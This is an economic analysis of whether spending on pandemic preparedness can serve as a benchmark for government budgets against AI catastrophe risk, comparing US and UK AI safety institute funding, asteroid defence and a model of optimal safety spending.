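# Whether Willingness to Pay for Pandemic Preparedness Transfers to AI Catastrophe Risk

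## What it means to transfer a willingness to pay

Pandemic preparedness is what governments spend on disease surveillance, stockpiles of masks and drugs, vaccine research and factory capacity before an outbreak. Spending once people are falling ill counts as response. Some governments have also started to pay for protection against an AI catastrophe, in which AI systems, or people misusing them, kill a large share of a population and possibly everyone. A government's AI safety budget covers testing AI systems, researching their safety and defending against harm from them.

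There is no settled method for deciding how big such a budget should be, but pandemics seem a natural benchmark. If a society's spending shows how much it will give up to avoid mass death from disease, perhaps it should give up a comparable amount to avoid mass death from AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) opens with a similar comparison, to the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during COVID-19. Economists call this kind of inference benefit transfer, and they have rules for when it is sound. They wrote those rules with cleaner rivers and safer air in mind, so it is not obvious how they apply to an event that could kill half a country.

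### Putting a price on a lower risk of death

Willingness to pay is the most that a person or a society would give up to obtain a benefit. The US Environmental Protection Agency prefers it to every other measure of what a policy is worth in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA (2024)). Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 might have paid $200 for it, so the price of a purchase doesn't show the buyer's willingness to pay.

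For policies that save lives, the benefit is usually a small cut in many people's chance of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay up to $1,000 to lower their risk of death this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one person who would have died will live. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, a rate of exchange between money and small risks. Because economists measured it on small risks, it is not the price of any particular person, and it does not imply that anyone would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

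Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to measure willingness to pay. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, which gives stated willingness to pay, or infer it from what people do, which gives revealed willingness to pay. For example, they can look at how much people spend on bike helmets and airbags, or how much extra pay they demand for servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes. American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies rely mainly on surveys.

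The resulting figure for the United States is around $10 million, though it varies by agency and year. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, as prices and incomes have risen. Agencies can also decide not to use such figures. Feldscher (2026) reported in January 2026, in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, that the EPA was dropping its longstanding practice of putting a money value on better health when it sets air pollution limits. The official value of a statistical life is therefore evidence about what people will pay, but whether to use it in setting a given budget is a political choice.

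A government budget is also a form of revealed willingness to pay, but it is weaker evidence than a worker's choice of job. The worker bears the risk and receives the wage, while a legislature spends other people's money on other people's risks, under pressure from lobbyists, and may never have considered what a life is worth. A budget also shows only what the government paid, which may be less than the most it would have paid. If vaccine research is cheap, a government that values lives highly can still have a small pandemic budget.

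### When a value carries over

Original valuation studies are slow and expensive, so agencies mostly reuse values from existing ones. This is called benefit transfer, and it applies a value estimated in one setting, the "study case", to a policy in another, the "policy case". The EPA illustrates the simplest version with water quality. A study finds that each household would pay $20 for a one-unit improvement, and the analyst multiplies $20 by the number of units of improvement under a new policy and the number of households affected. More careful versions transfer an equation, so the value can vary with income or initial water quality. Under either approach, the value is less certain in the new setting than in the original one.

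Under the EPA's guidelines, the study case and the policy case should be similar in three respects: the good itself, including its scale and whether it has substitutes; the starting level and the size of the change; and the population that benefits. Here the study case is pandemic preparedness and the policy case is an AI safety budget.

Population is the easiest condition to meet, at least if the same country's taxpayers would pay for both programmes. It is harder to show that the good is the same. Both programmes reduce the chance of mass death, but preparedness also helps with ordinary outbreaks, and more of its benefits stay in the country that pays. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on the paper by Jones, that a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, whereas a country that prevents an extinction prevents it for everybody.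 Each government therefore has an incentive to wait for another to pay for preventing extinction.

The size of the change is the biggest problem for transfer. The EPA advises against transferring a value when the change in the policy case is much larger or smaller than the one originally valued, or when the good is unique. Its example of a unique good is a national park, and the survival of a population is surely at least as hard to replace. The EPA also warns against applying a value that people held before an event to a policy that comes after it. A benchmark taken from spending during COVID-19 has the reverse problem, because it applies a value from during a catastrophe to AI safety spending, which has to come before one. Some of the EPA's advice cites the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to agencies on regulatory analysis. Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not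 Enough* that the Trump administration has since rescinded that edition, but the economic reasoning does not depend on the circular.

At $10 million per life, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk is worth $1,000 to each person, which people can and do pay. Removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million to each person, more than ten years of American GDP per head, and most people could not pay that. Models built for large risks therefore express willingness to pay as a fraction of consumption, which cannot exceed 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner acting for the whole population would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction from AI. This figure comes from a model of how people value consumption and survival, and scaling up a wage premium could not have produced it.

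### Three quantities that someone might transfer

People who compare pandemic and AI budgets do not always transfer the same quantity. One option is the share of GDP, which implies that a country should spend the same percentage of its GDP on AI risk as it does on pandemics. Another is spending per expected death, which is the budget divided by the probability-weighted number of deaths from the risk, whether or not the money prevents any of them. The third is spending per expected life saved, which is the budget divided by the expected number of deaths it prevents.

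The last of these connects to the value of a statistical life, through a formula that cost-benefit analysts use in one form or another:

*justified spending = value per life × population × probability of death from the event × share of the risk removed*

Each person's probability of death is the chance that the event happens multiplied by the fraction of people it would kill. The final term, the effectiveness of the spending, is the share of that risk the programme removes. The formula gives the most that a programme with that effectiveness could cost and still be worth it.

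The table uses an invented country to show how much the three candidates can differ. The country has 100 million people and a GDP of $5 trillion a year, and it spends $10 billion per decade on pandemic preparedness. All the figures are made-up round numbers.

| Over the next decade | Pandemic | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 2% | 1% |
| Share of the population it kills | 1% | 50% |
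| Each person's chance of dying in it | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Expected deaths | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of the risk the programme removes | 25% | 2% |
| Expected lives saved | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The pandemic budget equals 0.02% of the decade's GDP, $500,000 per expected death, or $2 million per expected life saved. Each figure gives a different budget for AI. Spending the same share of GDP gives $10 billion. Spending $500,000 per expected death gives $250 billion for 500,000 expected deaths. Spending $2 million per expected life saved gives $20 billion for 10,000 expected lives saved.

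The gap between $10 billion and $250 billion has nothing to do with how much the country cares about its citizens. Inferring a value per life from the pandemic budget and then applying it to AI uses the formula twice, and population and value per life cancel out. What remains is this:

*AI budget = pandemic budget × (AI probability of death ÷ pandemic probability of death) × (AI share removed ÷ pandemic share removed)*

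In the example, that is $10 billion × 25 × 0.08, or $20 billion again. Transferring a share of GDP in effect sets both ratios to 1, which assumes that the two risks are equally large and equally easy to reduce. Transferring spending per expected death accounts for the larger risk but assumes that AI safety money works as well as vaccine money. In the example, that means assuming a 25% cut in risk when the available programme delivers 2%. Only spending per expected life saved uses both ratios, but it is the hardest to calculate because somebody has to estimate how much good each programme does.

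### How errors travel

A value per life inferred from a budget is only as accurate as the other numbers in the formula. If the true chance of a pandemic in the invented country is 4% rather than 2%, the same $10 billion saves twice as many lives, so the inferred value drops to $1 million and the AI budget to $10 billion. If instead preparedness removes only 5% of the pandemic risk, the $10 billion saves 1,000 lives, so the inferred value is $10 million and the AI budget rises to $100 billion. This second result is perverse, because wasteful spending on pandemics makes a government appear to value life more, which implies that it should spend more on AI.

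One solution is to use what the government believed when it set the budget, rather than what the programme turned out to do. Those beliefs are the right thing to use in principle, but legislatures rarely record them, so a small budget might mean that legislators put a low value on lives, thought the disaster very unlikely, or doubted the money would help.

Chevalier inferred willingness to pay from actual spending on the American programme to detect and deflect asteroids. The result was about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Chevalier takes from Jones. This estimate depends on what Chevalier calls a back-of-the-envelope guess that the programme halved the risk. If the programme had removed only a tenth of the risk, the same spending would imply about $3.7 million per life.

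Chevalier also had to assume constant returns, meaning that each dollar buys as much safety as the one before. Usually the first dollars do more. Suppose the first $5 billion of the invented pandemic budget saves 4,000 lives and the second $5 billion saves 1,000. The average cost is still $2 million per life, but the government chose to spend the second $5 billion even though it cost $5 million per life. This suggests that the government values a life at $5 million or more, which raises the AI figure to $50 billion. Budgets are reported as totals, so people can normally compute only the average, which tends to understate willingness to pay.

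### Where pandemics and AI part ways

The many differences between a virus and an AI system matter to a budget comparison only if they change the value of a term in the formula.

The lack of precedents affects the probability term most. Pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19 have come roughly once a century, so Shulman and Thornley can start from an annual risk of 1% and argue about how much preparedness would lower it. No catastrophe of the size they mainly discuss, with at least five billion dead, has ever happened, and they call their AI estimates the most speculative of all. Informed people disagree about those odds by large factors, and the formula's result changes in proportion. If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the invented country is 0.1%, the $20 billion becomes $2 billion, and if it is 10%, it becomes $200 billion. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen that kills billions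 has no precedent either, so only natural pandemics have a track record to estimate from.

The share of the risk that a measure would remove is even less certain. Vaccines and protective equipment have worked before. NASA has deflected an asteroid, and Chevalier judges that technology much better defined than anything now available against AI risk. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and assume that it lowers the ten-year risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their best guess is 0.5 points. Both numbers are judgements, and the choice between them changes the benefits fivefold. When nobody can estimate the share removed, an analyst can solve for the break-even effectiveness, the smallest share at which benefits equal cost, and then consider whether it is believable.

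Value per life may not transfer directly from pandemics to AI, because economists value preventing some kinds of death more than others. Shulman and Thornley cite advice from the EPA and the UK Treasury to value preventing cancer deaths above preventing accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. They would extend this reasoning to engineered pandemics and nuclear winter, but they do not mention AI. If people would pay extra to avoid dying in a pandemic in particular, a value inferred from pandemic budgets would be somewhat too high for AI.

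Extinction raises a larger doubt about the same term. The formula adds up individual lives, which assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as losing each person separately. Chevalier grants that this assumption has precedent but doubts that it describes what societies will pay. People may care about the generations who would never be born, which would raise the value, or they may not respond to extinction as they do to a series of ordinary deaths, which could lower it.

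The formula also leaves out timing. Shulman and Thornley report two discount rates for US regulatory analysis, 3% and 7% a year. A life saved ten years from now counts for about three quarters as much as one saved today at the lower rate, and about half as much at the higher. If the AI danger is further off than the next pandemic, transferring the pandemic figure unchanged slightly overstates the value of AI spending.

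### Justify, understate, overstate

Pandemic spending rates imply a value per life, which can be put into the formula along with the probability of an AI catastrophe and the share of that risk an AI safety budget would remove. The rates *justify* the budget if the result is at least the budget's cost. They *understate* the case if the result is lower than the formula would give using the value people actually place on a lower risk of death, and *overstate* it if the result is higher. The official value of a statistical life is the usual stand-in for that value, though it is a poor one for very large risks.

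In the invented country, the official value of $10 million per life would support spending $100 billion on the AI programme. The $2 million per life inferred from the pandemic budget would support only $20 billion. Copying the pandemic budget's share of GDP gives $10 billion, which is also too low, while copying its spending per expected death gives $250 billion, which is too high. If the programme costs $15 billion, both values of a life justify it. At $60 billion, the official value justifies it but the inferred value does not. At $150 billion, neither does, and the programme would seem justified only to someone who assumed that AI safety spending works as well as spending on vaccines.

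## What governments budget for pandemics, AI safety and asteroids

No real government has a single pandemic budget like the invented country's $10 billion. American funding for pandemic preparedness is spread across several agencies, most of which also prepare for anthrax attacks or hurricanes, so any total depends on what is counted. Spending on AI safety and asteroid defence is easier to total, mainly because there is so little of it.

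### Counting the American pandemic budget

Four lines in the federal health budget fund most of what people usually mean by pandemic preparedness. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests that have no ordinary market. The Strategic National Stockpile holds medicines, masks and ventilators. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) preparedness line goes mostly to state and local health departments as grants. Project BioShield buys treatments and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

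| $ million | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, president's request | Fiscal 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,050 | 654 | 1,060 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938 | 1,060 |
| CDC preparedness and response | 913 | 489 | 924 |
| *Total without BioShield* | *2,963* | *2,081* | *3,044* |
| Project BioShield | 850 | 725 | 880 |
| **Total** | **3,813** | **2,806** | **3,924** |

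The figures for each line come from NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026), an analysis by the association of American county and city health officials. A US fiscal year runs from October to September and is named after the year in which it ends.

BioShield is for biodefence, meaning protection against deliberate attack. Excluding it lowers the 2026 total by 22%, to just under $3 billion, but the remainder is still not only for natural pandemics, because BARDA also develops treatments for anthrax and radiation sickness, and the stockpile holds smallpox vaccine. BARDA, the stockpile and BioShield all belong to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the final bill, *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, ASPR's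 $3.7 billion is for the health consequences of "bioterrorism and other public health emergencies". The summary does not give separate amounts for the two.

The mixture is a problem for a benchmark, because a legislator who would pay a lot to stop a terrorist might pay less to stop a virus that kills as many people. But it could also help, because some of the AI catastrophes that governments worry about involve people misusing AI as a weapon, and biodefence money may be the closer comparison for those.

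A broader count, covering all of ASPR (including its hospital programme and disaster medical teams) and CDC preparedness, comes to $4.6 billion. Adding CDC's lines for influenza planning ($231 million), emerging infectious diseases ($224 million), pathogen sequencing ($43 million) and a rapid response reserve ($25 million) brings the total to $5.1 billion. Research at the National Institutes of Health would raise it further, but the committee's summary of that agency's $48.7 billion has no line for pandemics. The American pandemic budget for 2026 is therefore between $3.0 billion and $5.1 billion, or more if NIH research is included. The table's figure of $3.8 billion is near the middle of that range and comes to about $11 for each of 340 million Americans, or roughly 0.012% of GDP.

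### Before and after COVID-19

In December 2019, a month before the first confirmed American case of COVID-19, Congress passed a fiscal 2020 budget that gave the same four lines about $2.85 billion: $562 million for BARDA, $705 million for the stockpile, $850 million for CDC preparedness and $735 million for BioShield. COVID-19 has since killed about 1.2 million Americans.

By 2026 the four budget lines had grown by a third in cash terms, but prices had risen by about a quarter, so most of the increase was inflation. BARDA's budget nearly doubled. CDC preparedness funding rose by only 7% and BioShield's by 16%, so both could buy less in 2026 than before the pandemic. The total fell from about 0.013% of GDP to about 0.012%.

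Anyone who treats the budget as revealed willingness to pay has to explain why the worst pandemic in a century changed it so little. Perhaps lawmakers already thought in 2019 that such a pandemic came about once a century, and COVID-19 only confirmed it. Perhaps they stop caring about a disaster once it is over. Or perhaps they would rather pay for response than preparedness, since Congress did spend enormous sums in 2020 and 2021. The budget totals are consistent with all three explanations, which have very different implications for how much the government values a life.

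In September 2021 the Biden White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year, largely on faster vaccines, treatments and tests. Congress never appropriated the money. The actual increase in the four budget lines between 2020 and 2026 was about $1 billion a year.

A March 2024 spending package increased BARDA's budget and put the stockpile in line for another $15 million, Axios (2024) reported. Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed the increases. But the package also took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money that Republicans called unnecessary, possibly including funds for genomic sequencing and contact tracing. That is more than a full year's funding for all four budget lines. Much of it was response money, so the cut does not appear in the preparedness totals, although sequencing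 is also useful before an outbreak.

The international record is worse. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparedness would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide, and that about $10.5 billion of it would need to come from new international financing. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened that year to raise part of that. By the end of 2024 donors had pledged roughly $3 billion in total, less than a third of one year's gap. The gap is based on estimated need, not willingness to pay, and the organisations that make such estimates often stand to manage the money. Still, the shortfall is what one would expect if each country hoped that others would pay. Chevalier's worry about free-riding on extinction risk seems to apply to ordinary pandemics too, at least to preparedness abroad.

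### Whose willingness to pay?

For 2027, the president asked for $2.8 billion for the four lines in the table, 26% less than the year before. The request would cut the main CDC grants to health departments from $735 million to $350 million and end the Hospital Preparedness Program. The House Appropriations Committee approved $3.9 billion for the four lines, a 3% increase over the year before.

Even the House bill provides less than that increase suggests. The House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) highlights $105 million more for developing and buying medical countermeasures, and full funding for Biothreat Radar, a programme to detect new pathogens early. Yet as NACCHO points out, ASPR as a whole would lose about $44 million, because the committee cut the hospital programme from $307 million to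 $70 million. Only a total that leaves out hospital preparedness would rise under the House bill.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own health bill on 16 November. In early December the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as still unsettled.

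The White House and the House committee arrived at totals more than $1 billion apart for the same year. Under the same assumptions about the risk and what the money does, a value per life inferred from the House figure would be 40% higher than one inferred from the president's. The amount economists describe as what "the government" is willing to pay is the result of a negotiation.

### The American AI centre

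The closest American equivalent for AI is a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which assesses the safety of new AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and as of late 2026 it is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

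For fiscal 2026 Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than twenty other organisations wrote to the House appropriators to ask for more. Their letter, ARI (2026), is mostly about American competitiveness and public trust in AI and does not mention catastrophe, so any increase Congress made in response would be weak evidence of what it would pay to prevent a catastrophe.

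Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits later spending but provides no money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called this amount "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to delay the bill, which the committee passed unanimously.

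Obernolte explained that nobody could yet say how much money the centre needed to do its job. He did not question the odds of a catastrophe, which is the more usual doubt about AI risk. Since the budget could be $20 million or $100 million depending on what a testing centre costs to run well, it is very weak evidence of how much Congress values the lives at stake.

The centre has since weakened. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had $10 million a year but had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will let politics or the AI industry influence the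 centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

The $10 million certainly understates what the US government spends on AI safety. It leaves out NIST's other AI work, some of which is relevant, and the research and testing that other agencies fund. Governments can also make companies pay for safety. A rule requiring AI developers to test their models might cost the companies billions and the Treasury almost nothing, and the companies' spending would be part of society's willingness to pay despite not appearing in a budget. In September 2026, however, President Trump asked the leading companies for voluntary "self-policing", and the administration has not said how it will check on them. Companies would spend money under such a pact for their own reasons, so that spending would show their willingness to pay rather than society's.

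### Britain spends more

Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of roughly $80 million, about eight times that of the American centre, according to the Associated Press. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so its budget per person is nearly forty times as large.

The gap is about to widen, because on 24 October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is about $160 million, or two years of the existing budget, at the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The announcement gives no period for the money, so it can't be converted to an annual figure.

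How much of the wider package counts as AI safety depends on the definition, as with pandemics. Reuters reported a total of around £600 million, but this includes a chip design academy and a fund for investing in British companies. If the AI safety budget covers defence against harm from AI as well as testing, it includes £130 million for two cyber defence projects and £165 million for biosecurity. With the institute's £120 million, that makes £415 million, or about £6 per head. Some of this spending would be useful even if AI posed no danger, because ordinary criminals also attack computer networks.

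Britain chose to spend far more per head on AI safety than the United States, even though its ministers face the same uncertainty about AI and have fewer leading AI companies to protect or regulate. This counts against the view that small AI budgets reflect a general unwillingness to pay for safety from an uncertain risk.

### Spending per expected death

The table compares budgets with risks over ten years, assuming that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country. Forecasts of the probability vary enormously, so the table uses three values. At $10 million a year, the US centre would spend $100 million over the period. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the expected deaths are 1% of 340 million, or 3.4 million, so the spending comes to about $29 per expected death.

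| AI budget | Per year | Per head per year | Per expected death at 0.01% | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | $0.03 | $2,900 | $29 | $2.90 |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | $0.06 | $5,900 | $59 | $5.90 |
| Withdrawn amendment | $100 million | $0.29 | $29,000 | $290 | $29 |
| UK institute before the increase | about $80 million | $1.14 | $114,000 | $1,140 | $114 |

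Counting all of NIST's $55 million for AI, instead of only the centre's share, would multiply the figures in the first row by 5.5, to about $160 per expected death at odds of 1%.

Shulman and Thornley start from a 1% annual chance of a pandemic about as bad as COVID-19. If the next one also kills 1.2 million Americans, the expected number of deaths over ten years is about 120,000. Ten years of the four budget lines cost $38 billion, so the government spends about $320,000 per expected death. Leaving out BioShield lowers this to $250,000, and using the broadest count of spending raises it to $430,000.

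The estimate is sensitive to rarer, deadlier pandemics. If we assume, purely for illustration, a 1% chance over the decade of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of the population, expected deaths rise to 460,000 and spending per expected death falls to about $83,000. The COVID-19 death toll is also an imperfect baseline because it came after years of preparedness spending and during a huge response, so it measures only the risk that remained. The risk without any spending would be higher, by an unknown amount.

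None of this closes the gap with AI. If the chance that AI kills all Americans within ten years is 1%, the American government spends about 11,000 times as much per expected pandemic death as its AI centre spends per expected AI death. If the chance is 0.01%, the ratio is still more than 100. The two would be equal only if the chance were about one in a million. Someone who believes it is that low can defend the current AI budget as in line with pandemic spending, but that is a very confident belief to hold about a new technology. Legislators may well hold it without ever having put a number on it.

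Matching the pandemic rate would produce very different AI budgets depending on the odds:

- at 0.01%, about $1 billion a year;
- at 1%, about $108 billion a year;
- at 10%, more than $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5% of GDP.

Matching the share of GDP instead gives $3.8 billion a year whatever the odds are. Even the lowest of these figures is about a hundred times the centre's budget.

Spending per expected death doesn't measure how many deaths the money prevents, so none of these figures is a recommendation. At the official $10 million per life, $38 billion is worth spending if it saves about 3,800 people over ten years, or roughly 3% of the expected deaths. If preparedness prevents more than 3%, the official value of a life would justify a larger pandemic budget. The AI centre's $100 million would need to save only ten expected lives, or about 3 in every million of the expected deaths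 at odds of 1%.

### What asteroid defence implies

Chevalier chose asteroids as a test case because, as with AI, a large enough one could kill everybody, and a country that prevents the disaster protects the rest of the world for free. Asteroids differ from AI risk in that astronomers can estimate the odds. Asteroids that cause mass deaths locally, often called city-killers, strike about once every 20,000 years. One large enough for a "possible collapse of civilization", in NASA's phrase, strikes about once every 700,000 years. Astronomers also revise the odds for individual asteroids as they observe them. For one city-killer, 2024 YR4, the estimated chance of hitting Earth peaked at 3% in February 2025 before further observations ruled the danger out.

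The asteroid that NASA deflected, by flying its DART spacecraft into it in 2022, was a harmless one of city-killer size.

Chevalier's figure of $0.75 million per life starts from a yearly chance of about 1.4 in a million that a civilisation-ending asteroid hits the Earth. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so the yearly chance that a city-killer hits it is 2% of 1 in 20,000, or 1 in a million. The two risks add up to 2.4 in a million per year. Chevalier guesses that the American programme halved this, which removes 1.2 in a million each year and 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected lives saved. The programme cost less than $2 billion from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025, which Chevalier rounds up generously to $3 billion. Dividing $3 billion by 4,100 gives roughly $0.75 million per life.

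Chevalier says the true figure could be higher because returns may have diminished, DART may have gone better than its planners expected, and NASA has to keep paying to watch the sky. It could also be lower, because Chevalier assumes that the reduction in risk is permanent but counts only ten years of it. Counting thirty years, without discounting, would give an implied value of about $250,000.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes a city-killer would kill all 340 million Americans. If one landing in the United States would instead kill a million people, the expected lives saved fall to about 2,400, almost all of them from civilisation-ending asteroids. The implied value of a life rises to $1.2 million, still well below the official value. But DART was tested on a small asteroid, and it is unclear whether the programme has reduced the risk from large ones as much. If it halved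 only the risk from city-killers, it would save about five American lives in ten years, at $600 million each. That is sixty times the official value of a life, which looks extravagant unless one also counts damage to property and lives abroad.

The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since a survey for small asteroids also finds large ones. Still, the conclusion that America underspends on asteroids depends on a guess about which asteroids the money protects against.

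Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per head as America. Studies of the value of a statistical life in Europe also find about half the American figure, so Europe and America underspend to a similar degree. Other countries spend almost nothing.

### Are AI budgets small because the risk is hard to measure?

The difficulty of estimating the odds of a catastrophe does not seem to fully explain why governments spend little on AI safety. The odds of an asteroid impact are measurable, the countermeasure has worked in a test, and the public supports asteroid defence (in a 2023 Pew survey cited by Chevalier, only 9% of Americans thought that NASA should not do it). Yet on Chevalier's numbers, the implied value of a life for asteroid defence is a tenth of the usual benchmark. If measurement were the only obstacle, asteroid defence should have reached that benchmark by now.

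But the answer changes when spending is measured per expected death. Without any programme, Chevalier's odds imply about 8,200 expected American deaths from asteroids over ten years, so $3 billion comes to about $370,000 per death. With the more realistic toll for city-killers, it is about $620,000. These figures do not depend on how much of the risk the programme removed, and they are fairly close to the $320,000 for pandemics. The odds of an AI catastrophe, unlike those of the other two risks, cannot be measured, but even if they are only 0.01%, the United States spends at most a hundredth as much per expected death on AI as on either asteroids or pandemics.

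The asteroid case shows that good measurements are not enough to raise spending to the level that the official value of a life would justify. The comparison with pandemics suggests that measurement may still make a large difference, but it is hard to be confident from only three risks that differ in many other ways.

One of those other differences is the minimum cost. A spacecraft costs hundreds of millions of dollars whether the asteroid risk is 1 in a million or 1 in a thousand, so the price of the hardware may explain the high spending per expected death better than any judgement about what lives are worth. An AI testing centre has no minimum budget below which it can do nothing, so its budget can start small and is easier to keep small.

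Low spending on asteroids could mean that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier's other explanation is that people care a great deal but cannot judge very small probabilities, so they never press politicians to spend more. That problem would be worse for AI, where experts disagree about the odds and voters cannot check whether a budget is adequate. Chevalier also notes that AI, unlike asteroids, promises large and immediate profits. If a country slowed its AI development for safety, others might speed up. Even a government that knew the odds exactly would therefore have a reason to spend little on AI safety, or at least to regulate little.

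Timing also complicates the comparison. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but for years it provided little money to do so. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began only in 2015. An estimate of the government's willingness to pay based on the 2010 budget would have been much lower than Chevalier's, although the asteroids were no less dangerous. The same problem may apply to the US government's AI centre, which is only about three years old.

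## The calculation that takes COVID-19 as the benchmark for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the response to COVID-19 as a benchmark for AI risk. The United States lost about 4% of GDP during the pandemic as Americans cut back on working, shopping and travelling in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Jones observes that many experts put the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade at 0.3% or higher, and suggests that a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile. The catastrophe in his calculation is human extinction. The 4% loss is more than 300 times the share of GDP that the United States spends on preparing for pandemics, which is about 0.012%.

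Jones concedes that the analogy has many limitations, then turns to the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's GDP per head of about $85,000. If the danger comes at some point in the next 20 years, avoiding it is worth roughly 5% of GDP a year. This assumes that the spending eliminates the risk, so Jones built a model in which spending only reduces it.

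### Deriving the spending rule

The model has one decision-maker, who stands for everybody and divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability *δ(x)*, which falls as spending rises. If it doesn't, life goes on, and the rest of it is worth *V*. The decision-maker chooses *x* to maximise

*u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V*

where *u(c)* is the satisfaction from consumption and *β* discounts the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar does as much good spent on safety as on consumption:

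*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V*

The left side is the satisfaction from an extra dollar of consumption. The right side is the cut in risk that an extra dollar of safety buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u′(c) × c* turns this into a rule about *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

*s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

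Effectiveness in this rule is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, not the share of the risk that a whole budget removes. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States was $56,000 in 2023, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years.

Jones then uses numbers meant to be low. The risk is 1%, the value of life is 180, and the elasticity is 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and since *s* is small, the share of GDP is also about 1.8%.

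In the January 2025 draft, Jones concluded that spending at least this much was "likely optimal". By March, Jones had softened this to "could be optimal", which is more accurate because 1.8% is not a true lower bound. The elasticity depends on how much a country already spends. When spending is close to zero, a 1% increase has almost no effect on the risk, so the elasticity can't be 0.01. To find out whether a country should start spending at all, Jones needed to specify how the risk changes with spending.

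### The calibrated model

In the full model, spending can remove only part of the risk. Each additional dollar removes a constant fraction of the remaining removable risk, so returns diminish. The table gives Jones's baseline assumptions and the ranges used in the simulations.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
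| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value placed on future generations | none | none |

Jones also assumes that people discount the future by 1% a year and that doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by three quarters.

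Under the baseline assumptions, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then varies the assumptions one at a time. If money can remove only 20% of the risk, the recommended spending drops to 5.9% of GDP. Halving either the risk or the value of a life gives 8.3%, and doubling the risk gives 23.2%. If people care about one future generation as large as the present population, the figure is 29.5%. More effective spending can lower the recommended budget, because reducing the risk then costs less. The figure is 12.5% when a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk.

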